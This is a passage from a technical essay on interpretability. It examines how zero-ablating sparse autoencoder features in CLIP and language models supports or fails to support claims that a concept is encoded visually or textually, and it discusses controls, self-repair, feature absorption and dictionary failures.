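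In the other experiment they edited Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator that relies on CLIP ViT-H/14. They gave it the prompt "Please draw an animal" and mixed in part of the embedding of a picture of a horse, again one group of coordinates at a time. The text-dominant coordinates produced a clear horse without the reference picture's background. The image-dominant coordinates brought over background and fur-like patterns, and distorted the image when the mixture was strong. The image-dominant coordinates also produced mostly black-and-white pictures when the reference was a sketch and colourful ones when it was an oil painting, while the text-dominant coordinates gave similar pictures for both.

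This evidence is a set of selected images, with no counts. If it holds up, the kind of object in a picture depends on coordinates that the score labels as textual, and the style and texture depend on those it labels as visual. That fits the idea that image-dominant features carry clothing detail in photographs of women. It fits less well with the idea that those features encode the category "woman", because "horse" is also a category, and it transferred through the text-dominant coordinates.

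Yan and colleagues list two limitations. They ran no human studies to check whether their interpretability measures match what people would call a visual or a textual feature. They also analysed only models of the CLIP family, so it is unknown whether the results extend to other architectures, such as models that generate text one token at a time. They used LLaVA only as the target of the attacks and did not zero any features inside it.

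## From a drop in accuracy to a claim about where a concept is

Yan and colleagues zeroed a group of features, saw gender classification get worse, and concluded that feminine concepts are mainly in image-dominant features. The step from the drop to the conclusion is an argument with four premises:

1. The features in the group hold the visual information.
2. Setting them to zero removes that information and nothing else.
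3. Accuracy fell because the concept was part of what the edit removed.
4. Accuracy fell by more than it would after an equal removal elsewhere.

If all four are true, the model encodes the concept visually. Any of them can be false even in an experiment without mistakes, but one more measurement can fix most of these problems.

### Does the group hold the visual information?

The labels are specific to one dictionary, and another dictionary may have hardly any features in the group. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares several kinds of sparse autoencoder on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The standard TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders produced many features that were active on only one modality, while matching pursuit found more features that responded to both.

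*Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trained CLIP so that its own embeddings are sparse, which makes a separate autoencoder unnecessary. An earlier study had found mostly single-modality features in autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP. Scored by the same method, most Sparse CLIP features were active on both images and text. Zeroing the image-dominant features would therefore remove little, and the test would probably classify most concepts as cross-modal. This is weaker evidence about ordinary CLIP, because Sparse CLIP is a different network and its training may have changed how it encodes concepts.

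The claim is easiest to defend if "visual" means only "in the image-dominant features of this dictionary" and the researcher repeats the test in a second dictionary trained with a different selection rule. If the results agree, they are less likely to come from how one autoencoder split its features.

Even then, the premise is reliable only if "visual" is meant narrowly, because a cross-modal feature that is active on a photograph also carries information from the pixels.

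### Does zeroing remove only that?

Li and Janson hold that an ablation should measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. A replacement value that misleads the readout makes this estimate too low. Zero can mislead the readout even though it is an ordinary value for a sparse feature, which is the usual defence for using it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale that makes this visible. They studied neurons that language models use to judge whether a statement is true, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite truth value. If a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the replacement value $v$ corresponds to the dose

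$$\lambda(v) = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its own activation, −1 when it is given its activation from the paired statement, and 0 at the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $4/(-2) = -2$, which moves the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

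The same arithmetic applies to a sparse feature with coefficient 3 on a photograph of a woman and 0 on a matched photograph of a man. Zeroing it on the woman's photograph is a dose of −1, which gives the feature the value it has on the man's. A readout with a fixed boundary may then answer "male" because its input is typical of a man, rather than because the input contains no evidence either way. A coefficient of 1.5 would favour neither answer, but the feature may rarely take that value.

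Zero-ablation gives the feature the same coefficient on every photograph, so the feature can no longer distinguish women from men. But it also leaves the readout's decision boundary in the wrong place, which can lower accuracy by itself. A researcher can refit the boundary after the edit or report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a boundary. If the boundary stays fixed, a drop in accuracy is doubtful evidence of where the concept is.

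Another option is to replace each coefficient with its value on a matched input that differs only in the concept. Li and Janson think this may be the best of the earlier ways to measure deleted information when a researcher can construct good pairs, but they note that constructing them takes human judgement for every new task and may be impossible for some. In a sentence, a researcher can swap a name. For a photograph of a woman, they would need a photograph of a man in the same pose and place, and it is unclear whether he should wear the same clothes. The edit removes clothing cues only if his clothes differ.

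### Was the concept in what the edit removed?

A feature can help a readout without encoding the concept. For example, a feature for football vocabulary may help a readout identify men in captions. One can test for this with inputs where the cue and the concept don't occur together, such as women in football kit. If removing the feature still lowers accuracy on those inputs, the feature is more likely to encode the concept.

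The opposite mistake is to conclude from unchanged accuracy that the concept is elsewhere. Li and Subramani zeroed sparse features in the language model Gemma-2-2B, using sentences in which two people appear and the model has to name the one who receives an object. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they zeroed the 256 features that ranked among the most important on at least half of the sentences. But when they zeroed the most important tenth of the features for each sentence separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

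A modality label is also based on an average over a dataset. If the model encodes "woman" through different features in a photograph of a surgeon than in one of a dancer, a fixed list of features may miss one set or both. Zeroing the strongest features for each photograph separately would show whether that is happening.

### Would an equal removal elsewhere do less?

Most studies make the removals equal by matching the number of features, as Yan and colleagues did in the gender test. Li and Subramani also matched the type of component, so if they removed ten attention heads, their control removed ten others chosen at random from the rest of the model.

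The same number of features can be a very different edit. The vector that an ablation removes is

$$r_S = \sum_{j\in S} z_j\,d_j$$

and its length depends on the coefficients and on the angles between the directions. Four features at right angles with coefficients of 3 add up to a vector of length 6. Four with coefficients of 0.5 add up to length 1. If image-dominant features have large coefficients on photographs, a random control with the same number of features will usually be a smaller edit, and the group will look important simply because the researcher removed more.

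Kousar and Zia's results for one block in the smallest MambaVision model show why the size of an edit matters. Replacing the block's output with the mean lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than for any other block, so an ordinary analysis would rank it as the most important. But a shuffled edit of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, averaged over ten shuffles. Any change of that size to the block's output does damage, so the drop contains almost no information about what the block computes.

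The number of shuffles matters too. With one shuffle, edits to three blocks of the largest MambaVision model seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than their shuffled controls. With ten shuffles, the differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09. Kousar and Zia also measured the differences relative to the total damage, with 0 meaning that the shuffled edits reproduce all of it. The smallest MambaVision scored 0.20, close to the attention-only Swin-T at 0.24, and DeiT-Small scored 0.91. The raw differences had made MambaVision look far less sensitive to content than Swin-T.

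A shuffled vector can also be too harsh a control. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled edit lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real edit lowered it by 1.4. Shuffling can move large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones, so Kousar and Zia ran a second control that keeps each number in its channel and flips signs at random. In MambaVision, the two controls gave consistent results.

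For a linear readout on CLIP's final embedding, removing a random vector is too weak a control. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the readout's direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03. Removing a feature with a cosine of 0.2 would therefore change the score more than six times as much as removing a random vector of the same length. A larger effect than that control's shows only that the feature's direction is related to the readout. A harder control removes roughly the same number of other features that are active on the same photograph, chosen so that the removed vector has the same length. Unlike a random vector, it uses directions that CLIP's embeddings contain.

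### Five claims about the same group

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion that the model "encodes the concept visually" could mean any of five things, each requiring its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier can decode the concept from the group | Train a new classifier on the group's coefficients alone | It beats the same classifier trained on random labels |
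| The readout needs the group | Keep the readout fixed and zero the group | Accuracy falls more than after a matched removal |
| The group suffices | Keep the readout fixed and zero all other features | Accuracy stays close to its starting value |
| Only the group carries the concept | Train a new classifier on everything outside the group, including the reconstruction error | It does no better than chance |
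| The model uses the group | Edit the vector inside the model and let the rest of the model run | The model's own output changes in the way the concept predicts |

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded. A flexible classifier can learn a lot from numbers that are only loosely related to the concept, which is why the comparison with random labels matters. Zero-ablation directly tests the claim that the readout needs the group. The result applies only to that particular readout, and a new classifier trained on the remaining features might recover the lost accuracy.

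The claim that only this group of features carries the concept is much stronger. If it were true, removing the group would reduce every readout to chance, so accuracy that falls but stays well above chance is evidence against it. Accuracy did stay well above chance in the gender test, although the test may not have removed the whole group. Claims like "feminine concepts are in image-dominant features" are easy to read as this stronger claim, which a drop of a few points cannot support.

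An embedding can contain information that the model doesn't use. An outside classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings can use any direction that distinguishes women from men, whereas CLIP compares the image embedding with caption embeddings. If the direction is at right angles to every caption embedding, the classifier will find gender in the image embedding, but removing the direction won't change any of CLIP's dot products. A claim about use therefore needs similarity to captions such as "a photo of a woman" as its readout. When the edit is at an intermediate layer, the readout is the output of the model's later layers.

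A change in the model's output isn't conclusive either. Kousar and Zia cite Makelov and colleagues, who found that replacing part of an activation can change a model's behaviour by switching on a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes through a route that the intact model doesn't use.

### When either feature is enough

The claims differ most clearly when two features carry the same information. Suppose a photograph activates a visual feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a shared feature with direction (0, 1), each with coefficient 1. The bias and the reconstruction error are zero, so the embedding is (0.6, 1.8). The readout uses only the second coordinate, the score, and classifies the concept as present if the score is above 0.5.

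| Features left | Embedding | Score | Above 0.5? | Above 0.9? | Above 1.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | (0.6, 1.8) | 1.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared only | (0, 1) | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Visual only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | no | no | no |

With the threshold at 0.5, the visual feature and the shared feature are each enough for the readout, so removing only one changes nothing. Removing both drops the score to 0. A researcher who zeroed one group at a time might wrongly conclude that the concept is somewhere else entirely.

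The last two columns change only the threshold. At 0.9 the readout needs the shared feature but not the visual one, so the concept looks cross-modal. At 1.2 it needs both. If photographs without the concept score 0, all three thresholds give perfect accuracy before the edit, so that accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The conclusion about where the concept is therefore depends on the threshold, which papers are unlikely to report.

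Reporting the score along with the accuracy helps a lot. Removing the visual feature lowers the score by 0.8, and removing the shared one lowers it by 1.0. These drops add up to the full 1.8 only because the readout is linear. Accuracy doesn't drop when either feature is removed alone, but it is lost entirely when both are removed.

The example also shows that zeroing a feature labeled "visual" may remove more than visual information. The visual feature has a cosine of 0.8 with the shared direction, so most of what the edit removes points the same way as the shared feature.

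Something similar happens in real networks. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Shuffled edits of the same size in the same blocks lowered it by 4.2 points, or by 7.8 when the researchers kept the edits aligned with one another, as the real ones are. So the blocks carry content, including the one whose removal alone did no more harm than a shuffled edit, but we can see this only by removing them together. Blocks are much larger units than sparse features, and the features in CLIP could be more redundant than these blocks or less.

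### Keeping only one group

The converse of ablation is to keep one group and remove everything else:

$$\tilde{x}^{\text{keep}}_S = b + \sum_{j\in S} z_j\,d_j$$

With only two features, keeping one is the same edit as removing the other. With image-dominant, text-dominant and cross-modal groups the two tests differ, because keeping only the image-dominant features removes both of the other groups at once. The two results together say more than either alone:

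| Removing the group | Keeping only the group | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The group has what the readout needs, and little else can replace it |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The group carries the concept, and so do other features |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The group supplies part of the evidence |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The readout gets the concept from other features |

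With a threshold of 0.5, the example photograph belongs in the second row for both features. Accuracy holds when either feature is removed, so ablation alone would leave both the second and last rows possible. Keeping each feature in turn rules out the last row.

Keeping only one group is a harsher edit than removing one, since it sets most of the active features to zero. The bias $b$ also stays, and a readout may do better than chance on the bias and a few strong features for reasons unrelated to the concept. The natural control is to keep a random group of active features with the same combined length. By removing every single-modality feature, Dhimoïla and colleagues in effect kept only the shared features, and they used caption matching as the readout.

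### When later layers make up for the loss

Everything so far assumes that the readout stays the same when its input changes. But a model's later layers compute new values from the edited vector, and these can partly cancel the edit.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much the score falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond.

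The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late processing layers that normally lower the score of the leading word lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading a small drop as a sign that a component is unimportant.

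Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between what a head contributes to the correct word's score and how much the score drops when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later computation has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal between words, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

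Part of the repair requires no other component to respond. Before a language model scores the next word, it divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, the division enlarges everything that remains, as cosine similarity does in CLIP. With $S$ for the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ for the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

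$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

for a head with no later layers after it. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, and a tiny rescaling has hidden almost 40% of the loss. On the words where one head in the Pythia-160M model mattered most, zeroing it shortened the final vector every time. Replacing it with its mean did so in 98.75% of cases, and using its value from other text did so in 90.66%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair of direct effects. They thought it unlikely that the rest has a single explanation.

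In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that the component that seems to compensate was already counteracting the removed one before the intervention. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for each unit the first one adds. Together they contribute $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.2 instead of 2. The network appears to have made up for 0.8 of the loss, but the later neuron followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

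To test this, they varied the dose in steps. A backup component should do nothing until most of the signal is gone, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested had a reliable linear response, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the edit could reach followed the same rule.

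The result covers only one kind of task in the four larger models, judging whether statements are true or false. It also covers only neurons chosen because they visibly promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so an ablation that overshoots gives less predictable results. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The two studies use different models, tasks and measures, so the share due to rescaling is still uncertain.

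None of these studies used a vision-language model. In the gender test, the edit comes after the last layer of CLIP, so no later layer can compensate, although a cosine readout still rescales the edited embedding. When a researcher edits features inside an encoder, later layers can compensate, which can make a group of features look less important than it is. If they make up for missing text-dominant features but not for missing image-dominant ones, a concept that depends equally on both will look visual.

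### Crossing the groups with the concepts

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with brain injuries. If a patient with damage in one area speaks badly but understands well, the area may be specific to speech, or speaking may be harder than understanding and suffer first from any damage. If a second patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks well but understands badly, a difference in difficulty can't explain both patients. This pattern is called a double dissociation.

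The equivalent for sparse features is to remove each group while testing each concept. Here are two made-up results for photographs, with losses in points:

| Concept | Case A: image-dominant removed | Case A: text-dominant removed | Case B: image-dominant removed | Case B: text-dominant removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Man | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

In case A, "woman" depends more on image-dominant features and "man" more on text-dominant ones, which is a double dissociation. In case B, both concepts depend four times as much on image-dominant features as on text-dominant ones, but removing either set lowers accuracy three times as much for "woman" as for "man". A researcher who removed only image-dominant features would see drops of 12 for "woman" and 4 for "man" in both cases and could not tell them apart.

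The fully crossed design removes each feature group from each input, photographs and captions, for each concept, which gives eight measurements. When the gender test's results are split by gender, they include only four of these. Some of the eight will be small whether the model encodes the concept visually or textually, because image-dominant features are mostly inactive on captions and text-dominant features are mostly inactive on photographs. A size-matched control for every measurement would show which ones are small for that reason.

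Even a double dissociation can be misleading when "woman" and "man" are the two answers of one classifier. Suppose that removing one group of features pushes the answers towards "male", as in the earlier example with 65% accuracy for women and 89% for men, and that removing the other group pushes them towards "female", with 89% for women and 65% for men. This is a perfect double dissociation, but each edit may have removed the same small amount of information about gender and moved the decision boundary in opposite directions.

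A two-way readout only distinguishes women from men, so it gives a single AUC for both concepts, and using the AUC doesn't make them comparable. Testing whether "woman" and "man" are in different places requires a separate readout for each, such as "a woman or no person" and "a man or no person", and a threshold-free measure for both.

Li and Subramani's study of language models comes closest to a crossed design on a larger scale. For each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, they collected the parts of the model that ranked in the top 10% for importance on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each collection and tested all six tasks. Their "specificity gap" is the loss on a task from removing its own collection minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' collections.

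The gap for whole attention heads and processing blocks was 0.7 percentage points with one method of ranking importance and 5.4 with another. For individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. The Gemma-2-2B experiments also included sparse autoencoder features, with the reconstruction error kept in place. There, the gap was 28.3% of the starting accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and blocks. The feature collections were about a tenth the size of the neuron collections.

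The comparison with a random control would have missed this. With the ranking method that gave the 0.7-point gap, removing a task's own heads and blocks lowered accuracy more than removing random parts of the same number and type. The difference averaged 56% of the starting accuracy over the tasks and five models. The collections were important, but mostly for all the tasks. A matched control tests whether a group matters more than an arbitrary one, so a crossed design is needed to test whether it matters for this concept in particular. Sparse features can at least be specific, which helps with claims about modality, but the evidence for this specificity comes from one language model and six text tasks.

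### Finding a concept and changing it

Researchers often want to know where a concept is so that they can change it, for example to make a model rely less on gender, but finding a concept doesn't guarantee that they can change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied facts stored in language models. Causal tracing locates a fact by running the model on corrupted input and restoring activations from an intact run, piece by piece. According to Kousar and Zia's summary, where causal tracing finds a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

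Li and Subramani suggest that changing particular weights to alter one fact may affect other behaviour if many tasks use the same weights. They add that their results apply less directly to methods that change directions in a model's activations, which is what zeroing a sparse feature does.

Even if an experiment clearly showed that "woman" depends on image-dominant features in CLIP, it would not show that removing those features is the best way to reduce a gender bias. Features for dresses and hair also help to describe clothes. Someone who wants to reduce the bias has to remove the features, measure the bias again, and check what else got worse.

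## How learned dictionaries mislead the test

Every control so far assumes the dictionary is sound. A size-matched control, for example, can't show that the ablated group captures everything the model encodes about the concept, or that retraining the sparse autoencoder would produce a similar group. Researchers have documented several dictionary failures, mostly in language models and in vision encoders without a text component, so we can only partly infer how these failures affect a test of whether a concept is encoded visually or textually.

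### One concept over several features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a task with one correct answer for every input, naming the first letter of a word. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words such as "dog", and trained a linear classifier (a probe) to read the letter from the model's internal vector for the word. Then they looked for sparse features that also identified the first letter. One dictionary had two features for L, one active on a small "l" and the other on a capital. This is called feature splitting, so zeroing the capital-L feature does not change the model's internal vector for "lamp".

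To detect concepts split across several features, researchers trained probes that could use only a few features and scored them with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. A perfect detector scores 1. If allowing a probe one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split. Splits were more frequent in sparser dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more troublesome case, in which a dictionary has separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use the general category.

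Splitting distorts a comparison of modalities when it is uneven. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as an allocation problem. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when the dictionary spends $n_i$ features on it, training chooses the allocation that minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

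where $N$ is the size of the dictionary. A concept that is common, or that takes many forms, therefore gets more features. Photographs of women probably vary more than the words for women do. Suppose the dictionary spends eight image-dominant features and two text-dominant ones on "woman", all active on the same photograph and equally strong. An experimenter who removes the same number from each group, as Yan and colleagues did, removes all the text-dominant evidence but only a quarter of the image-dominant evidence. The concept would look more textual than it is. This is a prediction from a simplified model, which assumes that each feature belongs to only one concept.

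Another problem in models that process image patches is that a feature for an object is often active on only some of the object's patches, and different features take over on the others. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues show this in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) and trace it to the training loss, which is computed separately for each patch and then summed. Shuffling the patches of every image would not change the loss, so it does not favour a feature that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces.

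Mencattini and colleagues' remedy splits each patch's coefficients into a smooth part that resembles its neighbours' and a part for local detail. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the features matched concepts better with all four sparsity rules tested, but the reconstruction lost fine detail. The researchers argue that concepts don't depend on that detail, which is more plausible for "grass" than for a small cue such as an earring.

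Liao and colleagues found that in the generative model Qwen2.5-VL, the inputs that activate an image feature are much less similar to each other than those that activate a text feature. At layer 15, an ordinary dictionary had a similarity score of 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text. Zeroing a single text feature in such a model is likely to be a cleaner edit than zeroing a single image feature, and the resulting losses aren't comparable.

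### When a specific feature replaces the general one

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general feature exists and looks right. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for "wedding dress" and one for "woman", and every wedding dress in the data is worn by a woman. Here are two dictionaries with directions of length 1:

| Photograph | Embedding | Separate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
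| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in ordinary clothes | (0, 1) | "woman" 1 | "woman" 1 |
| Bride | (1, 1) | "woman" 1, "dress" 1 | "bride" 1.41 |

The "bride" direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct both photographs exactly. For the bride, the absorbing dictionary uses one active feature with a coefficient of 1.41, instead of two whose coefficients sum to 2, so training for sparsity favours it. Its "woman" feature is then off on every photograph of a bride.

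Chanin and colleagues produced absorption on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the autoencoder's general feature switched off wherever its specific feature was active, and the specific feature's direction became the sum of the two original directions. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

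In Gemma-2-2B, one feature detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was off on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Zeroing it lowered the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other feature did. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect after the probe's direction was removed from it, which shows that the feature for the word contained the information about the letter.

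Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The count is conservative because it includes only cases where one absorbing feature outweighs all others and the general feature is completely off. It also relies on ablation, which fails after layer 17 because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to a different position in the text. Karvonen and colleagues later replaced the ablation with each feature's direct contribution to the probe, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as more consistent across layers.

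Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to CLIP in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and on image patches in Gemma-4, a recent model that accepts images. They linked general features to specific ones by how often they were active together. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries or smaller numbers of active features inside larger ones, reduced absorption in its usual form. But a softer form remained, in which both features are active but the general one is weaker when the specific one is stronger. The trends were similar across the three models, so they attribute the problem to how the autoencoders train rather than to the embeddings.

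Absorption can make a cross-modal concept look visual. Suppose the "woman" feature is cross-modal and the "dress" and "bride" features are image-dominant, because captions seldom mention the dress. With all image-dominant features zeroed, the separate dictionary decodes the bride to (0, 1), which a readout still recognises as a woman, but the absorbing dictionary decodes her to (0, 0). "Woman" then looks visual on these photographs, although images and captions share the direction that represents it. Zeroing only the cross-modal "woman" feature misleads in the opposite direction, because it doesn't change how the absorbing dictionary decodes the bride, so the feature looks unnecessary.

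The same CLIP experiments revealed a feature that grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look different but share the word "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions. A score based on activity would show only that the feature is active on photographs, which is little evidence of where the grouping came from.

A small dictionary avoids some absorption but has the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when an autoencoder has too few features for two concepts that occur together, it mixes them into one. Suppose a quarter of photographs show a woman, a fifth of those show a wedding dress, and the dictionary has one feature for both, with an encoder row equal to its direction. If that direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from "woman" towards "dress", the average squared error is

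$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

which is smallest at about 13 degrees. Subtracting this feature from the photograph of a woman in ordinary clothes turns (0, 1) into about (−0.22, 0.05). The edit has removed "woman" and also pushed the photograph away from "dress", which was never there. The dictionary in the gender test has only as many features as the embedding has coordinates, so hedging is a more likely problem there than in the larger dictionaries of Dhimoïla and colleagues.

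### Content that the dictionary leaves out

Decoding discards the reconstruction error, while subtraction keeps it. If the error contains information about the concept, then with either method the loss from zeroing image-dominant features understates how much a readout depends on what the model computed from the photograph.

How much task performance depends on the reconstruction error varies widely. In the smaller CLIP, as reported earlier, replacing embeddings with reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 25 points. Olson and colleagues compared a linear classifier trained on a model's original embeddings with one trained on the sparse coefficients. Their autoencoders had eight features per embedding coordinate and were trained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, or over the subset that a test set covers.

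| Test images | DINOv2 embedding | DINOv2 coefficients | CLIP embedding | CLIP coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

On ordinary photographs the coefficients did slightly better than the embeddings, but on artistic renditions DINOv2 lost nearly nine points. So a dictionary can look complete on images like its training data and lose a good deal on others. These figures don't isolate the dictionary's error, though, because the coefficients give the classifier more inputs than the embedding does, and Olson and colleagues suggest that more tuning might have raised the embeddings' scores.

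The choice of directions can also push visual content into the reconstruction error. Some methods build an image's embedding from the text embeddings of concept words, so that every feature has a name. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that image embeddings can't be fully reconstructed this way because their geometry differs from that of text embeddings. Their method rotates the text directions to suit the images and preserves the similarities between images instead of the exact embeddings. An ablation test on a dictionary of text directions would find only textual features, and whatever those features can't express about a photograph would be in the error.

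A partial remedy is to treat the reconstruction error as one more component, next to the image-dominant, text-dominant and cross-modal groups. Chanin and colleagues already keep the error in place when they ablate features, so that inserting the autoencoder doesn't change the model's output. A modality test also requires measuring, separately on photographs and captions, the loss from removing the error alone, $A(x)-A(\hat{x})$, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the error alone. If that classifier does well on photographs, part of the concept is in the error. A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, since Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of the error doesn't decompose linearly.

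### When zeroing changes too little

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make language models forget hazardous biology. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. One question for Gemma-2B, about antibiotic resistance in bats, activated a feature for evolution and natural selection, mainly on the correct answer.

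They set this feature to a fixed value wherever it was active. At 0, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99, and at −5 very little changed. Between −18 and −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99, with no loss on unrelated questions. By comparison, the feature's largest coefficient on the whole set of biology questions was 10.88. They concluded that zeroing was ineffective and negative values were necessary.

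The results can't support a similar rule for locating a concept. In a linear readout, changing a feature's coefficient from $z$ to $-c$ changes the score by $-(z+c)(w\cdot d)$. Suppose a photograph's score for "woman" is 2, a feature with coefficient 1 supplies 0.1 of it, and a score below 0 means "man". Zeroing the feature leaves 1.9. Setting it to −20 leaves −0.1, which flips the answer even though the feature supplied only 5% of the score. Any feature that contributes to "woman", however slightly, would do the same with a large enough $c$. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where −1 means giving the feature the value it has on the opposite input, a feature that goes from 10 to −20 and would be 0 on the opposite input receives a dose of −5.

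Farrell and colleagues also found signs that the negative values did more than delete knowledge. The model gave high probability to a wrong answer, whereas a model that had only lost the knowledge might be expected to spread its probability across the possible answers. In one control, they kept the same trigger but inserted the direction of a random feature. This removed much less knowledge than the real directions did in Gemma-2-2B, but as much in the older Gemma-2B. The Gemma-2B result suggests that the features in that model mostly served to detect biology text, and that a large change to the activations in almost any direction was enough to remove the knowledge.

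Later results show that zeroing can have a strong effect. In Li and Subramani's experiment, zeroing each sentence's most important features all but eliminated the correct answer. Zeroing the single biology feature may have failed because other features, or the reconstruction error, carried enough of the answer. Later unlearning methods use different edits. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive sparse autoencoders and cites a 2025 method that projects activations using a subspace found by an autoencoder. Projecting out a direction removes everything along it, including contributions from other features and the error, whereas zeroing a feature removes only that feature's contribution.

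Zero is easier to defend than a negative value in a test of modality, because a sparse feature is off on most inputs. If zeroing the group changes nothing, it is better to look for the concept in other features and in the reconstruction error before trying negative values.

### Training the dictionary again

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data learn different features. Li asked whether ablating a feature in a vision encoder changes the encoder's output in the same way as ablating its closest counterpart from a dictionary trained with a different random seed.

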